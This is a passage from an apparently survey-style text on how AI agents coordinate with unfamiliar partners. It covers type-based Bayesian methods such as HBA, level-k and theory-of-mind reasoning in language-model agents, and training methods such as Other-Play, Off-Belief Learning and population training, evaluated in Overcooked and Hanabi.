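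Bowling and McCracken (2005) used a related idea, a "play book" of behaviours for a whole team, with a role for each member. Barrett and colleagues (2011) gave an agent a list of types in the pursuit game, where several predators must surround their prey on a grid. According to Albrecht and Stone, the agent could perform well even when the list did not include its teammates' true types, as long as it included similar enough types.

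### Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, turned the approach into a general algorithm called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). It combines Harsanyi's types with Richard Bellman's equation for planning over time. The description here follows the later version by Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, for an agent with one partner.

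The designer supplies a list of types and a prior probability P(θ) for each type θ. Write H for the history so far and π(b | H, θ) for the probability that a partner of type θ takes action b after that history. The agent updates its beliefs as a goal-inferring agent does, with types in place of goals:

P(θ | H) ∝ P(θ) × the product, over all past steps, of π(partner's action | history at that step, θ)

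It then calculates the expected payoff of each action a that it could take itself:

E(a | H) = Σ_θ P(θ | H) × Σ_b π(b | H, θ) × Q(a, b | H)

The sums average over the partner's possible types and the actions each type might take. Q is the value of the agent doing a while the partner does b:

Q(a, b | H) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a, b) × [u(s, a, b) + γ × max_a′ E(a′ | H′)]

Here T is the probability that the situation changes from s to s′, u is the immediate payoff, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight given to later payoffs. H′ is the history with this step added. The agent takes the action with the highest E, observes what its partner does, and repeats the calculation.

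E appears inside the formula for Q, so the agent looks ahead through possible continuations of the game. It also updates its beliefs at each imagined step, because the calculation uses P(θ | H′). An action can therefore be worth taking for what it would reveal about the partner, even if it lowers the immediate payoff. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's original formula kept the agent's current beliefs throughout the lookahead, so it omitted this benefit.

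Suppose an agent can cook alone for 2 points a round, or hand an onion to its partner. A responsive partner takes the onion and the pair earns 3 points. An unresponsive partner ignores it and they earn nothing. The two types behave identically unless offered an onion, and the agent initially thinks them equally likely. Offering an onion earns an average of 1.5 points that round, less than cooking alone. But the offer reveals the partner's type, so from then on the agent can earn 3 points a round with a responsive partner, or cook alone for 2 if the partner is unresponsive.

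| Rounds left | Always cook alone | Offer an onion, then do what is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 24 |

The agent tests its partner when three or more rounds remain, although nobody programmed it to experiment. Many learning agents explore by occasionally acting at random. Albrecht and Stone warn that random exploration ignores how a partner may react, since some partners permanently stop cooperating after one bad experience. HBA includes that reaction in its calculation if the list contains such a partner.

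Looking ahead takes a lot of computation. If two players have two actions each, ten rounds allow 4¹⁰ possible sequences, about a million, and each further round multiplies that number by four. Barrett and colleagues reduced the computation by sampling simulated futures, drawing a type for every teammate in each one according to the agent's current beliefs.

Some recent systems prepare a response to each type in advance, so the agent only has to recognise which type it faces. *ReCollab* (2025) uses a language model to classify the teammate from a summary of its behaviour, then follows the policy prepared for that type. *RecBayes* (2025) trains a recurrent network to recognise known teams and tasks without ever seeing the full state of the environment or the teammates' actions, and it worked in environments with nearly a million states. An agent that plays the response to its best guess needs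 much less planning, but it does not choose actions to gain information.

### What the agent can be sure of learning

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy proved that HBA's predictions eventually become correct under three conditions:

- The partner's true type is on the list.
- Every type on the list has a prior probability above zero.
- The partner keeps the same type throughout.

The partner may still learn and change its behaviour, as long as its type describes how it does so. Under these conditions, for any margin of error ε, however small, there is a time after which

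(1 − ε) × predicted probability ≤ true probability ≤ (1 + ε) × predicted probability

for every future course of the game that could really occur. The proof extends a 1993 theorem by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer to games in which the situation changes as people play.

An agent can predict its partner's actions correctly without identifying the partner's type. Albrecht and colleagues describe two types that cooperate as long as the agent does. If the agent defects, the first type starts defecting permanently with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.5. Suppose the agent considers the two types equally likely, defects once, and finds that its partner now defects every time. The odds are then 5 to 1 that the partner is the second type, a probability of 83%. That probability stays the same however long the game lasts, because both types behave identically from then on.

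If the agent never defects, its predictions are perfect from the start, but it learns nothing about how its partner would respond to a defection. The theorem covers only futures that the agent's own behaviour can lead to, so an agent can predict its partner perfectly and still not know whether some untried action would have worked better.

The theorem also puts no limit on how long learning takes, but in practice it was often quick. In *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015), HBA played 78 different two-player games with a list of ten possible partner types that always included the true one. It often identified the type after 3 to 5 rounds, and in most cases in under 20.

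Even so, the choice of prior could affect the agent's payoffs long after it had identified its partner. The prior influenced the agent's first few actions, and the partner adapted to them, which changed the rest of the game. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced this effect, because the agent could see how to steer the game back towards higher payoffs, but sometimes increased it. Giving every type the same prior probability can therefore affect payoffs too, even though it looks neutral.

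### When the partner switches types

The third condition is hard to meet with people, who may try one approach for a while and then another. Albrecht and colleagues show what goes wrong with a partner whose type is drawn at random each round. Type A always takes action A, and type B always takes action B. Once the partner takes action A, the agent's probability for type B falls to zero. When the partner later takes action B, the probability for type A also falls to zero. The agent then has to divide zero by zero to update its beliefs, which leaves them undefined.

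Allowing each type to make occasional mistakes avoids zero probabilities but leaves the agent slow to revise its estimate. After 20 rounds of action A, it needs 20 rounds of action B before it assigns the two types equal probability again.

Albrecht and colleagues propose the sum posterior, which adds the probabilities a type gave to the partner's past actions rather than multiplying them as the standard update does. One wrong prediction therefore doesn't erase a type's total. If one type always takes action A and another always takes action B, and the partner has taken A six times and B four times, the totals are 6 and 4, so the agent gives the types probabilities of 60% and 40%. Over time, these probabilities approach the true rates at which the partner uses each type.

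The sum posterior can fail in cases that the standard update handles. Suppose the partner always takes action A, and the list contains type A and a type AB that picks A or B with equal probability. After n rounds, type A has a total of n and type AB has n/2, so the agent assigns them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, no matter how long it watches. It keeps expecting action B one time in six from a partner who never takes it. The standard update would halve the odds of type AB every round and soon all but rule it out.

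Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior converges to the right probabilities if, in the long run, the types on the list choose different actions from one another and do not act randomly. Designers can try to write lists that meet these conditions, but many realistic types overlap in the actions they choose. For example, two cooks with quite different habits will both pick up an onion when the pot is empty.

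An agent can also give recent actions more weight. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested this in a foraging game where players collect food on a grid and some items take several players to lift. The partner changed its type every 10 to 20 steps. With recency weighting, HBA was as efficient as a version that always knew the partner's current type.

In a harder version, with three players and eight items, HBA's list contained none of its partners' true types. It still earned more than twice as much per step as three learning algorithms that did not use types, and more than three times as much with recency weighting. It completed about 83% of the games, and the others 73% to 75%. Six people who took the agent's place completed every game, and the best of them was more efficient than even an HBA agent given its partners' true types.

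Albrecht and Ramamoorthy then tested HBA on 427 visitors to a science exhibition. Each visitor played 20 rounds with HBA and 20 with a learning algorithm that had no types, without knowing which was which. Of these visitors, 186 played the prisoner's dilemma, for which HBA had a list of five simple strategies, including tit-for-tat. Both programs earned about the same, but in over 28% of HBA's games, both sides cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the other program. HBA could use its list to predict how people might react to a defection several rounds later, whereas the other program had to observe each reaction before it could predict it.

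The remaining 241 visitors played rock-paper-scissors, where HBA's winning rate was 54% and the other program's was 44%. HBA did better because it detected changes in type sooner. It estimated that people changed type every 2.5 rounds in rock-paper-scissors and every 5 rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. These estimates depend on HBA's list of types, because a person who consistently followed one strategy missing from the list could also appear to switch between the strategies on it.

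### Reasoning depth as a type

The partner types described so far react to the agent's actions but do not try to predict them. A partner with theory of mind does try to predict them, so its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the agent. This brings back the endless chain of beliefs that Harsanyi wanted to avoid. Many researchers limit the chain to a fixed length and treat that length as part of the partner's type.

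Level-k models do this in the simplest way. A level-0 player follows some fixed rule without thinking about anyone else. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on:

action at level k = best response to the action at level k − 1

Interactive POMDPs apply the same idea to longer tasks with hidden information. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which the agent cannot see the whole situation and keeps a probability for each possibility. In an interactive POMDP, the agent also keeps probabilities for possible models of the other agent. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) distinguishes "subintentional" models, such as a fixed habit, from "intentional" ones, in which the other agent has beliefs, preferences and abilities and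 chooses rationally. The paper calls an intentional model a type, so a type in this sense does explain the behaviour.

A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about possible level-0 agents, and a level-2 agent considers level-1 agents as well.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the benefit with a game in which two agents face the same two doors. One door hides a tiger, and an agent that opens it loses 100 points. The other hides a prize worth 10. An agent can give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. A level-0 agent can only assume that this happens at some constant rate. A level-1 agent can estimate when the other has heard enough to open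 a door, and listen for the door's creak.

An agent that considers M models at every level and reasons l levels deep has to solve on the order of M^l planning problems. With ten models per level, that means about 10 problems at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3, and each may be hard to solve.

An agent may also be unable to tell how deeply a partner reasons from the partner's behaviour. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, give the example of two players who each claim a share of some items and get nothing if their claims exceed the number available. If there are ten identical items and a level-0 player claims six, a level-1 player claims the remaining four. A level-2 player then claims six, so its claim can't be distinguished from the level-0 player's.

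Zhang and Sarkar designed games in which each of the first ten levels of reasoning leads to a different action, and tested four language models on them. The models usually chose correctly when told how deeply their opponent reasoned, but did much worse when they had to infer this from 30 of the opponent's past moves. Most errors came from reasoning the wrong number of steps, and few came from miscalculating the best response.

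### Theory-of-mind orders in cooperation

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested what depth of reasoning does for cooperation. They describe agents by their theory-of-mind order, which is how many steps deep an agent reasons about what its partner thinks of it:

- An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings.
- An order-1 agent assumes that its partner is order 0, predicts its action and picks the action that goes best with it.
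- An order-2 agent does the same but assumes that its partner is order 1.

In the simplest game, two players each choose A or B for 15 rounds. They earn 5 points whenever their choices differ, for a maximum of 75. Each sees the other's previous choice, and the game begins as if they had just made the same choice, say A.

An order-0 agent sees that its partner chose A and switches to B. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. If one agent switches and the other stays, they coordinate at once and have no reason to change again. If both switch or both stay, their choices match again and they face the same problem in the next round.

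Mu and colleagues had the language model Llama 3.3 70B play each role. They also tested a version of the game in which players see how often their partner has made each choice, a grid so narrow that one player must step aside for the other, and a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen. The table gives averages over 30 attempts, counting failed attempts as the maximum number of steps. A range means the result depended on which agent took which role.

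| Orders of the two agents | Points, last choice visible | Points, all choices counted | Steps in the narrow grid (limit 30) | Steps in Overcooked (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 7–8 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 7–8 | 49–51 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 16–22 | 30 | 95–99 |

Pairs of agents whose theory-of-mind orders differed by one coordinated almost perfectly, while other pairs mostly failed. A pair needs only one agent that predicts the other correctly, because that agent can then choose an action that fits. When an order-1 agent is paired with an order-2 agent, the order-1 agent predicts its partner incorrectly, but the order-2 agent predicts correctly, so they succeed. In the other pairs, neither agent predicts the other correctly.

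A mismatch is unusually harmful in these tasks because the agents are nearly deterministic and the situation is symmetrical, so two agents that reason alike keep getting in each other's way. A little randomness would solve the choosing game without any theory of mind. If both players tossed a coin after every identical choice to decide whether to switch, they would coordinate half the time, lose one round on average before succeeding, and score about 70.

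Mu and colleagues found that mismatches mattered less when players had three options, so that either of two replies would work with any choice, and the language model's answers were more random. When each player could see the other's last choice, mismatched pairs scored 41 to 66 and pairs one order apart scored 47 to 74. Because the number of options and the randomness changed together, the results do not show how much each contributed.

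### An agent that estimates its partner's order

An agent that does not know its partner's order can treat the three orders as three types. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent simulates a partner of each order to predict what each would do next. It picks one prediction, chooses the action that fits it, and then checks which of the three predictions were right. Mu and colleagues tried two rules for picking the prediction.

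Follow-the-Leader counts each order's wrong predictions and uses the order with the fewest. Hedge gives each order a weight that starts at 1, and multiplies it by 1/e (about 0.37) after every wrong prediction. It then draws an order at random, in proportion to the weights. If orders 0 and 2 have each been wrong once and order 1 has not, the agent has a 58% chance of using order 1 and a 21% chance of using each of the others. Hedge never rules an order out, so it avoids the zero probabilities that broke the standard update.

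| Partner | Points, Follow-the-Leader | Points, Hedge | Overcooked steps, Follow-the-Leader | Overcooked steps, Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 75 | 73 | 44–45 | 47 |
| Order 1 | 70 | 70 | 52 | 53–58 |
| Order 2 | 75 | 73 | 45–48 | 46–48 |
| Another adaptive agent | 0 | 68 | 51 | 51 |

In the choosing game with the last choice visible, the adaptive agent scored nearly as many points with a fixed-order partner as an agent of the right order did. Follow-the-Leader lost only one round with an order-1 partner, because it needed that round to detect that the partner was not order 0.

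But two Follow-the-Leader agents never coordinated in this game. The scores suggest that the agent assumes order 0 when the orders are tied, which would explain the failure. Each agent starts by expecting the other to switch, so both stay. Each then concludes that its partner must be order 1 and will stay again, so both switch. All three orders have now been wrong once, so they are tied again and the cycle repeats. Each agent treats its partner as fixed, but the partner is adapting too. Hedge avoids this cycle because it draws at random, so two identical agents soon act differently. Its score of 68 is close to what coin tossing would achieve.

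Mu and colleagues also paired their agents in Overcooked with two that do not use language models: a simple planner and a policy learned in advance by population-based training, in which many agents train alongside one another. The adaptive agent usually classified both as order 0. Averaged over different partners, it took 48 steps with Follow-the-Leader and 49 with Hedge, compared with 56 to 65 for agents of fixed order. The trained policy also took 49. Estimating the partner's order clearly improved on assuming the wrong one, but in this kitchen it gave no clear advantage over the trained policy, which does not estimate order.

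### Why deeper modelling is not always better

An agent in these models does best when it reasons one step further than its partner. Going further than that can do as much harm as not going far enough, because the agent then anticipates reasoning that its partner isn't doing. In Mu and colleagues' tasks, an order-1 agent succeeds with an order-0 partner, but an order-2 agent fails for this reason. The ability to reason more deeply therefore helps only if the agent can also tell how deeply to reason with a given partner.

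People do not seem to reason very deeply in such games. Albrecht and Stone cite an analysis by Colin Camerer and colleagues, who estimated that people reason 1.5 steps deep on average. They also cite simulations by Harmen de Weerd and colleagues, in which reasoning beyond the second level brought no significant benefit in repeated rock-paper-scissors or negotiation. Deeper reasoning can still be useful when the players' interests differ. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) lists unpredictable negotiations, negotiations with incomplete information and games of limited bidding as cases where it helps most.

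Longer chains of reasoning also leave more room for error. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that nobody can answer correctly with a shorter chain of reasoning than intended. When asked directly, four leading language models answered 73.5% of first-order questions correctly but only 20% of fourth-order ones, and people struggled too. A special method scored 22 percentage points higher than other strong prompting methods on fourth-order story questions, so part of the difficulty lies in how the models approach the task.

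Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that an agent that models its partner only to a fixed depth may fail to predict one that reasons further. An agent with no limit would have to model a partner that is fully modelling it, which leads to a contradiction much like the one that prevents any program from deciding whether every other program will stop. This is less of a problem in cooperation, because only one of the agents needs to predict the other well. In Mu and colleagues' choosing game, order-0 agents, which do not model their partners, scored the full 75 points with a partner that could predict them.

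## The case for policies learned in advance

Goal models and lists of types both require a designer to decide beforehand what an agent should notice about its partner. Researchers who prefer policies learned in advance distrust that step because people behave in ways hand-built models don't predict, and an agent that plans around a wrong prediction can fail badly.

Carroll and colleagues saw such failures when they paired planning agents with a simulated person, a network trained to imitate recorded human play. One planner expected its partner to move as efficiently as possible and scored far below what was achievable, largely because the simulated person moved more slowly than the plan required. A second planner used another imitation network to model its partner, trained on different recordings of people in the same kitchen, and got stuck in loops. It did well when given an exact model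 of its partner. Since the faulty model was learned from data, learning a model instead of writing it by hand is not enough to avoid the problem.

Planning during the encounter also takes time. Carroll and colleagues could run their planners in only two of their five kitchens. Inverse planning has become much faster since then, but a trained policy still does nearly all of its computing before the encounter. Mirsky and colleagues note that policies prepared in advance can handle large or continuous sets of situations and actions, where the tree search that many type-based agents use may work poorly. But they favour planning with types when a team is likely to be an unfamiliar mix of individuals, because the agent can reason about each one separately.

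The third reason is that, with training, the designer doesn't have to specify what matters about a partner. A designer who lists partners' possible goals may forget that some cooks are slow. An agent that practises with enough different partners learns from reward to respond to whichever differences affect the score.

Researchers have developed two families of training methods. Convention-avoidance methods stop private conventions from forming. Population methods have the agent practice with many simulated partners, which can have their own conventions and habits.

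### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play, which changes the partner an agent practises with. In self-play, the partner uses the policy it trained with. In Other-Play, it uses that policy after a random relabelling of everything that the rules treat as interchangeable. Write φ for a relabelling and φ(π₂) for the partner's policy under the new labels. Training looks for the pair of policies that maximises

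average over all φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

In the ten-lever game, the nine levers worth 1 point are interchangeable. Two players who always pull the third lever score 1 in self-play. After a random relabelling, the partner's "third lever" could be any of the nine, so they match one time in nine and average 0.11. The tenth lever has a different value, so relabelling never swaps it with another lever, and two players who choose it always score 0.9. Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer adopts Other-Play, another designer cannot do better than by adopting it too.

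In Hanabi, the five card colours are interchangeable. Other-Play shows each agent its own random shuffle of the colours during training, so the agents can't rely on a code such as "red means play your newest card". Adding Other-Play to the learning method that scored 2.52 in cross-play raised its score to 15.32. It also raised the score of a stronger version of that method, which trained agents to predict which cards were playable, from 17.65 to 22.07.

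Other-Play also did better than self-play with human partners. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Both agents faced the same 20 decks, each time with a different person. Teams with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games, while teams with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85%. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 decks and tied on two.

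Other-Play requires the designer to specify what is interchangeable, and it blocks only conventions that depend on telling interchangeable things apart. For example, one of the Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention works however the colours are shuffled, so Other-Play does not block it, but a stranger would not understand it.

### Off-Belief Learning

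A convention works only if an agent infers something from its partner's choice of action. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) controls how much an agent may infer. At the first level, the agent interprets its partner's past actions as if they had been chosen at random, but plans as if both of them will act sensibly from now on. If the partner hints that a card is green, the agent learns only that the card is green, because a random partner's choice of hint would not depend on what else it could see.

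In a small example game, Alice sees whether a pet hidden from Bob is a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or off, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet too, or end the game for 1 point. Bob then guesses the pet, for +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess, for 0.5.

Self-play agents use the light as a code and score 10 with their own partners. About half of the training runs settle on the opposite code, so agents from different runs score either 10 or −10 together. With Off-Belief Learning, Bob treats the light as meaningless and declines to guess, so using the light is worth 0.5 to Alice. Ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5. She removes the barrier in every run, and Bob understands her every time.

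A level-k player does worse in this game. At level 1, Alice expects Bob to act at random even after he has seen the pet, so she sees no benefit in giving up points to show it to him and ends the game for 1 point. Off-Belief Learning avoids this because it assumes random play only for past actions.

The method can then add reasoning one step at a time. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had taken them, and so on. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, a level-2 agent infers that the partner probably knows a reason not to make it. The agent learns this limited theory of mind entirely before the encounter, and the designer chooses its depth. Hu and colleagues proved that in games where players take turns, each level has exactly one solution for a given starting policy and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices. Separate training runs should therefore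 produce compatible agents.

The method was tested in Hanabi, which has a maximum score of 25. Its unfamiliar partners included a network that imitates human players and a bot that communicates mainly through colour hints.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human imitator | With the colour-hint bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 | 4.05 |
| Level-k reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 | 12.36 |
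| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 13.21 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 18.74 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 21.78 |

Agents with no conventions scored nearly 21 points. When paired with the human imitator, the level-4 agent scored almost twice as much as the Other-Play agent, and most of the benefit of extra reasoning came from going from level 1 to level 2.

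A later comparison with human play also points to level 2. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) calculated the risk of each card played in Hanabi from only what the player had been told and could see. Conventions carry extra meaning, so players who rely on them fail less often than this risk implies. The gap measures how much the conventions help. On the conventions that people and Off-Belief agents both used, people did no better than level 2. People also used conventions earlier and later in the game than the agents did, so an agent that reasons as deeply as a person may still misjudge when a human partner is using one.

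An Off-Belief agent does not learn an individual partner's habits. Hu and colleagues point out that their method does not capture how people often adapt to each other and introduce new conventions during a game. Population training is meant to produce agents that adapt in this way.

### Training with many partners

In population training, a designer builds a set of simulated partners and looks for the policy π that maximises

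average over all partners in the population of J(π, partner)

The result is a best response to the whole population. How well it works with people depends on how closely the population resembles them.

Carroll and colleagues built their training partner from human data. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, trained a network to imitate half of the recordings, and used reinforcement learning to train an agent alongside this imitator. For comparison, they also tested an agent trained in self-play and one trained in a population of agents that learned together. They recruited 60 people online, and each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitator outscored both of the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the rest. In some cases, people scored higher with this agent than with another person.

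The lead was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspected that real people learned to work around the habits of the self-play agents, which the simulated person could not do. The agent also did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the imitator was a poor model of human play.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that an agent could work well with people without training on recordings of them. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 self-play agents from different random starting points. It keeps three snapshots of each agent, taken before training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end. The different starting points give the partners different conventions, and the snapshots give them different levels of skill. A final agent then trains with all 96 partners, whose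 policies are frozen, so it has to adapt to them.

In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of partners. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with agents trained in self-play, in a population that learned together, or with an imitator (p < 0.001 in each case). People also preferred it to all three, although the preference over the imitator-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047). It moved more than the other agents in four of the five kitchens, which suggests it got stuck behind people less often. Where there were two pots, it used both about equally, as people do.

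The snapshots mattered more than the number of agents. The table gives average deliveries in longer games, with simulated partners.

| Training population | With a human imitator | With an untrained partner |
|---|---|---|
| 32 agents, three snapshots each | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| 32 agents, final snapshot only | 4.7 | 1.0 |

By comparison, increasing the number of agents from 4 to 128, with snapshots, raised deliveries with the imitator only from 8.4 to 10.8, and 32 agents were enough for nearly all of that gain. An agent trained only with experts, even many of them, is poorly prepared to work with a beginner.

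The advantage over human data was less clear. Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, so their imitator had little to learn from. Liang, Chen and colleagues later compared the two sources of partners in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024). They found that training with human data was highly effective for playing with real people, especially in a new and more complex kitchen.

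### Covering more of the ways people play

Random starting points produce variety only by accident, so one alternative is to train for variety directly. Maximum-entropy population training, as Ni and colleagues describe it, averages the action probabilities of all the partners and rewards the population when this average is spread widely over the available actions. For example, the average is evenly spread if one cook always goes left and another always goes right, but not if both always go left.

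But partners that move differently may still follow the same overall strategy. Other researchers therefore look for partners that score badly with one another, which suggests that their conventions are incompatible. This can produce agents that sabotage the game when they detect an unfamiliar partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, a method that prevents this. In a test with 25 people in Coordination Ring, CoMeDi's agent was the only one of four to beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner.

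All these partners still pursue the reward the designer chose. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. A Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored this preference and added onions to the person's tomato soups, making the soups worthless. None of the agent's training partners had such a preference. Designers can create such preferences by giving each simulated partner an extra random reward, as Ni and colleagues did for their population.

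Liang and colleagues generate new partners instead of collecting a fixed set. Their method, GAMMA, trains two linked networks on recorded games between people, between programs, or both. An encoder summarises how a player behaved as a short list of numbers, z, and a decoder predicts the player's next action from z and the player's history so far. The trained decoder can act as a partner for any value of z, including values between those of two players in the data. The agent then trains with a partner generated from a newly drawn z in every game.

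If the designers have a few recordings of people, they can encode them and draw z mostly from the region where those encodings fall, so that more of the practice partners behave like people. GAMMA improved the scores of several earlier methods with real human partners, whether its training data came from people or programs.

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) builds on this idea with GOAT, a method that searches a generative model for partners that expose the agent's current weaknesses. It looks for partners that cause high regret, which is the gap between what the agent scores with a partner and what it could have scored. A saboteur causes little regret because no agent could do well with one, and the generative model limits the search to plausible partners. GOAT outperformed earlier methods in Overcooked, in simulation and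 with people.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) is closer to the type-based approach. Its agent learns a set of strategies from data and a best response to each, then estimates during the game which strategy its partner is using. The agent also worked well with people, but the paper claims only that it can adapt to partners whose strategies resemble those it has learned.

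### Many kitchens, one partner

All the Overcooked agents above practised in the kitchens where researchers later tested them. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if a single agent had to learn to cook in many kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Their agent practises only with itself, but in kitchens generated at random from up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ possibilities. A habit such as always walking clockwise helps in only some of these kitchens, whereas staying out of a partner's way helps in most.

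The agent had never seen the five original kitchens, but on average it did better in cross-play there than agents trained specifically for them. The researchers then generated 100 more kitchens that were new to every agent. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play or with E3T, the leading single-kitchen method at the time, scored zero in all of them. Jha and colleagues argue that these agents had learned sequences of movements tied to one layout, not the structure of the task.

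The results with people were mixed. In a study with 80 participants in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the cross-environment agent scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T. It still scored lower than E3T after extra practice in the test kitchen. Yet people rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and more enjoyable than the other agents, and it collided with them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that it loses points by accommodating people with poor plans. Scores alone don't measure this accommodation, because an agent can also earn points by making the person adapt to it.

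E3T, the agent that scored highest with people, has a partner model of a sort: a network that predicts its partner's actions. E3T also trains with a partner that sometimes acts at random, and the study did not separate the effect of this training from that of the network.

These results weaken one argument for goal models, that only an agent that understands its partner's goal can cope with a new layout. A policy trained on enough layouts can cope too. But every kitchen in this study had the same rules and rewards. A goal model could plan for a new recipe as soon as someone described it, and the study doesn't show that the trained policy could do the same.

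### Why the best trained policy acts like a Bayesian

The strongest theoretical argument for learning in advance is that a policy with memory, if training finds the best one, must act as if it were inferring its partner's type. The argument starts from the objective that Mon-Williams and colleagues used. Before each game, chance draws a partner z with probability p(z), and the agent is not told which. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

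average over z drawn from p(z) of the expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) when π plays with z

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ sets the weight of later rewards.

Let h be everything the agent has seen and done so far in a game. If we collect all the training games in which h occurs, they won't contain the partners in their original proportions. Partners who tend to produce h will be more common. The share of these games played with partner z is

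P(z | h) ∝ p(z) × probability of what the agent saw, given z and its own actions

This is Bayes' rule. The probabilities of the agent's own actions drop out, because it chose them without knowing z. Across these games, the average future reward for taking action a is

Σ_z P(z | h) × Q(h, a, z)

where Q is the expected future reward if the agent takes action a with partner z and then continues with its policy. If the policy chose an action with a lower value than some alternative, switching would raise its average score, so it would not be the best policy. After every history that can occur in training, the best policy must therefore choose an action that a Bayesian agent could also choose.

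Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination does the same calculation during play, with the training partners as its types and p(z) as its prior. In principle, the two approaches lead to the same behaviour, including actions that test a partner. The argument is only about behaviour, so the learned policy's network need not contain anything that looks like a probability.

The earlier example of the agent that can cook alone or offer its partner an onion shows what this means in practice. Cooking alone earns 2 points a round. Offering an onion earns 3 with a responsive partner and nothing with an unresponsive one. Over ten rounds, the totals are:

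| Policy | Responsive partner | Unresponsive partner | Average if half are responsive | Average if one in ten is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cook alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Always offer | 30 | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| Offer once, then adapt | 30 | 18 | 24 | 19.2 |

If half the training partners are responsive and half are not, the policy with the best average score tests its partner and adapts. Nobody has to program the test or tell the agent that there are two types of partner.

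### Where the argument can fail

Training may not find the best policy. Suppose the agent has learned to always cook alone. If it starts to offer an onion in the first round but still ignores the reply, its average falls from 20 to 19.5. If it learns how to respond to a reply but never makes an offer, it gains nothing. It benefits only if it changes both habits, and a learning method that improves the policy in small steps may never make both changes. Ni and colleagues argue that, for reasons like this, a single best response tends to settle into a generalist policy that hardly adapts.

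The training partners may also differ from the people the agent will meet. If only one in ten training partners is responsive, the best policy is always to cook alone, since testing a partner averages only 19.2 points. The agent will then miss 10 points with every responsive person it meets. A Bayesian agent with the same prior would do the same, so the argument doesn't rule out errors caused by poorly chosen training partners. The training population is in effect an unstated list of partner types. If a person does something that no training partner did, the argument gives no basis for predicting how the agent will react, because no reward in training depended on that reaction.

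Finally, the agent needs enough memory. Without memory, the agent in the example cannot tell the first round from the second or remember whether its partner took the onion, so it can do no better than 20. A recurrent network has memory but must learn what to keep in it. Strouse and colleagues trained their agent's memory on stretches of 100 steps, but their test games lasted 300 steps with people and 540 with programs. Their agent therefore had little direct training in using evidence from much earlier in a game.

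### Partner models that emerge from training

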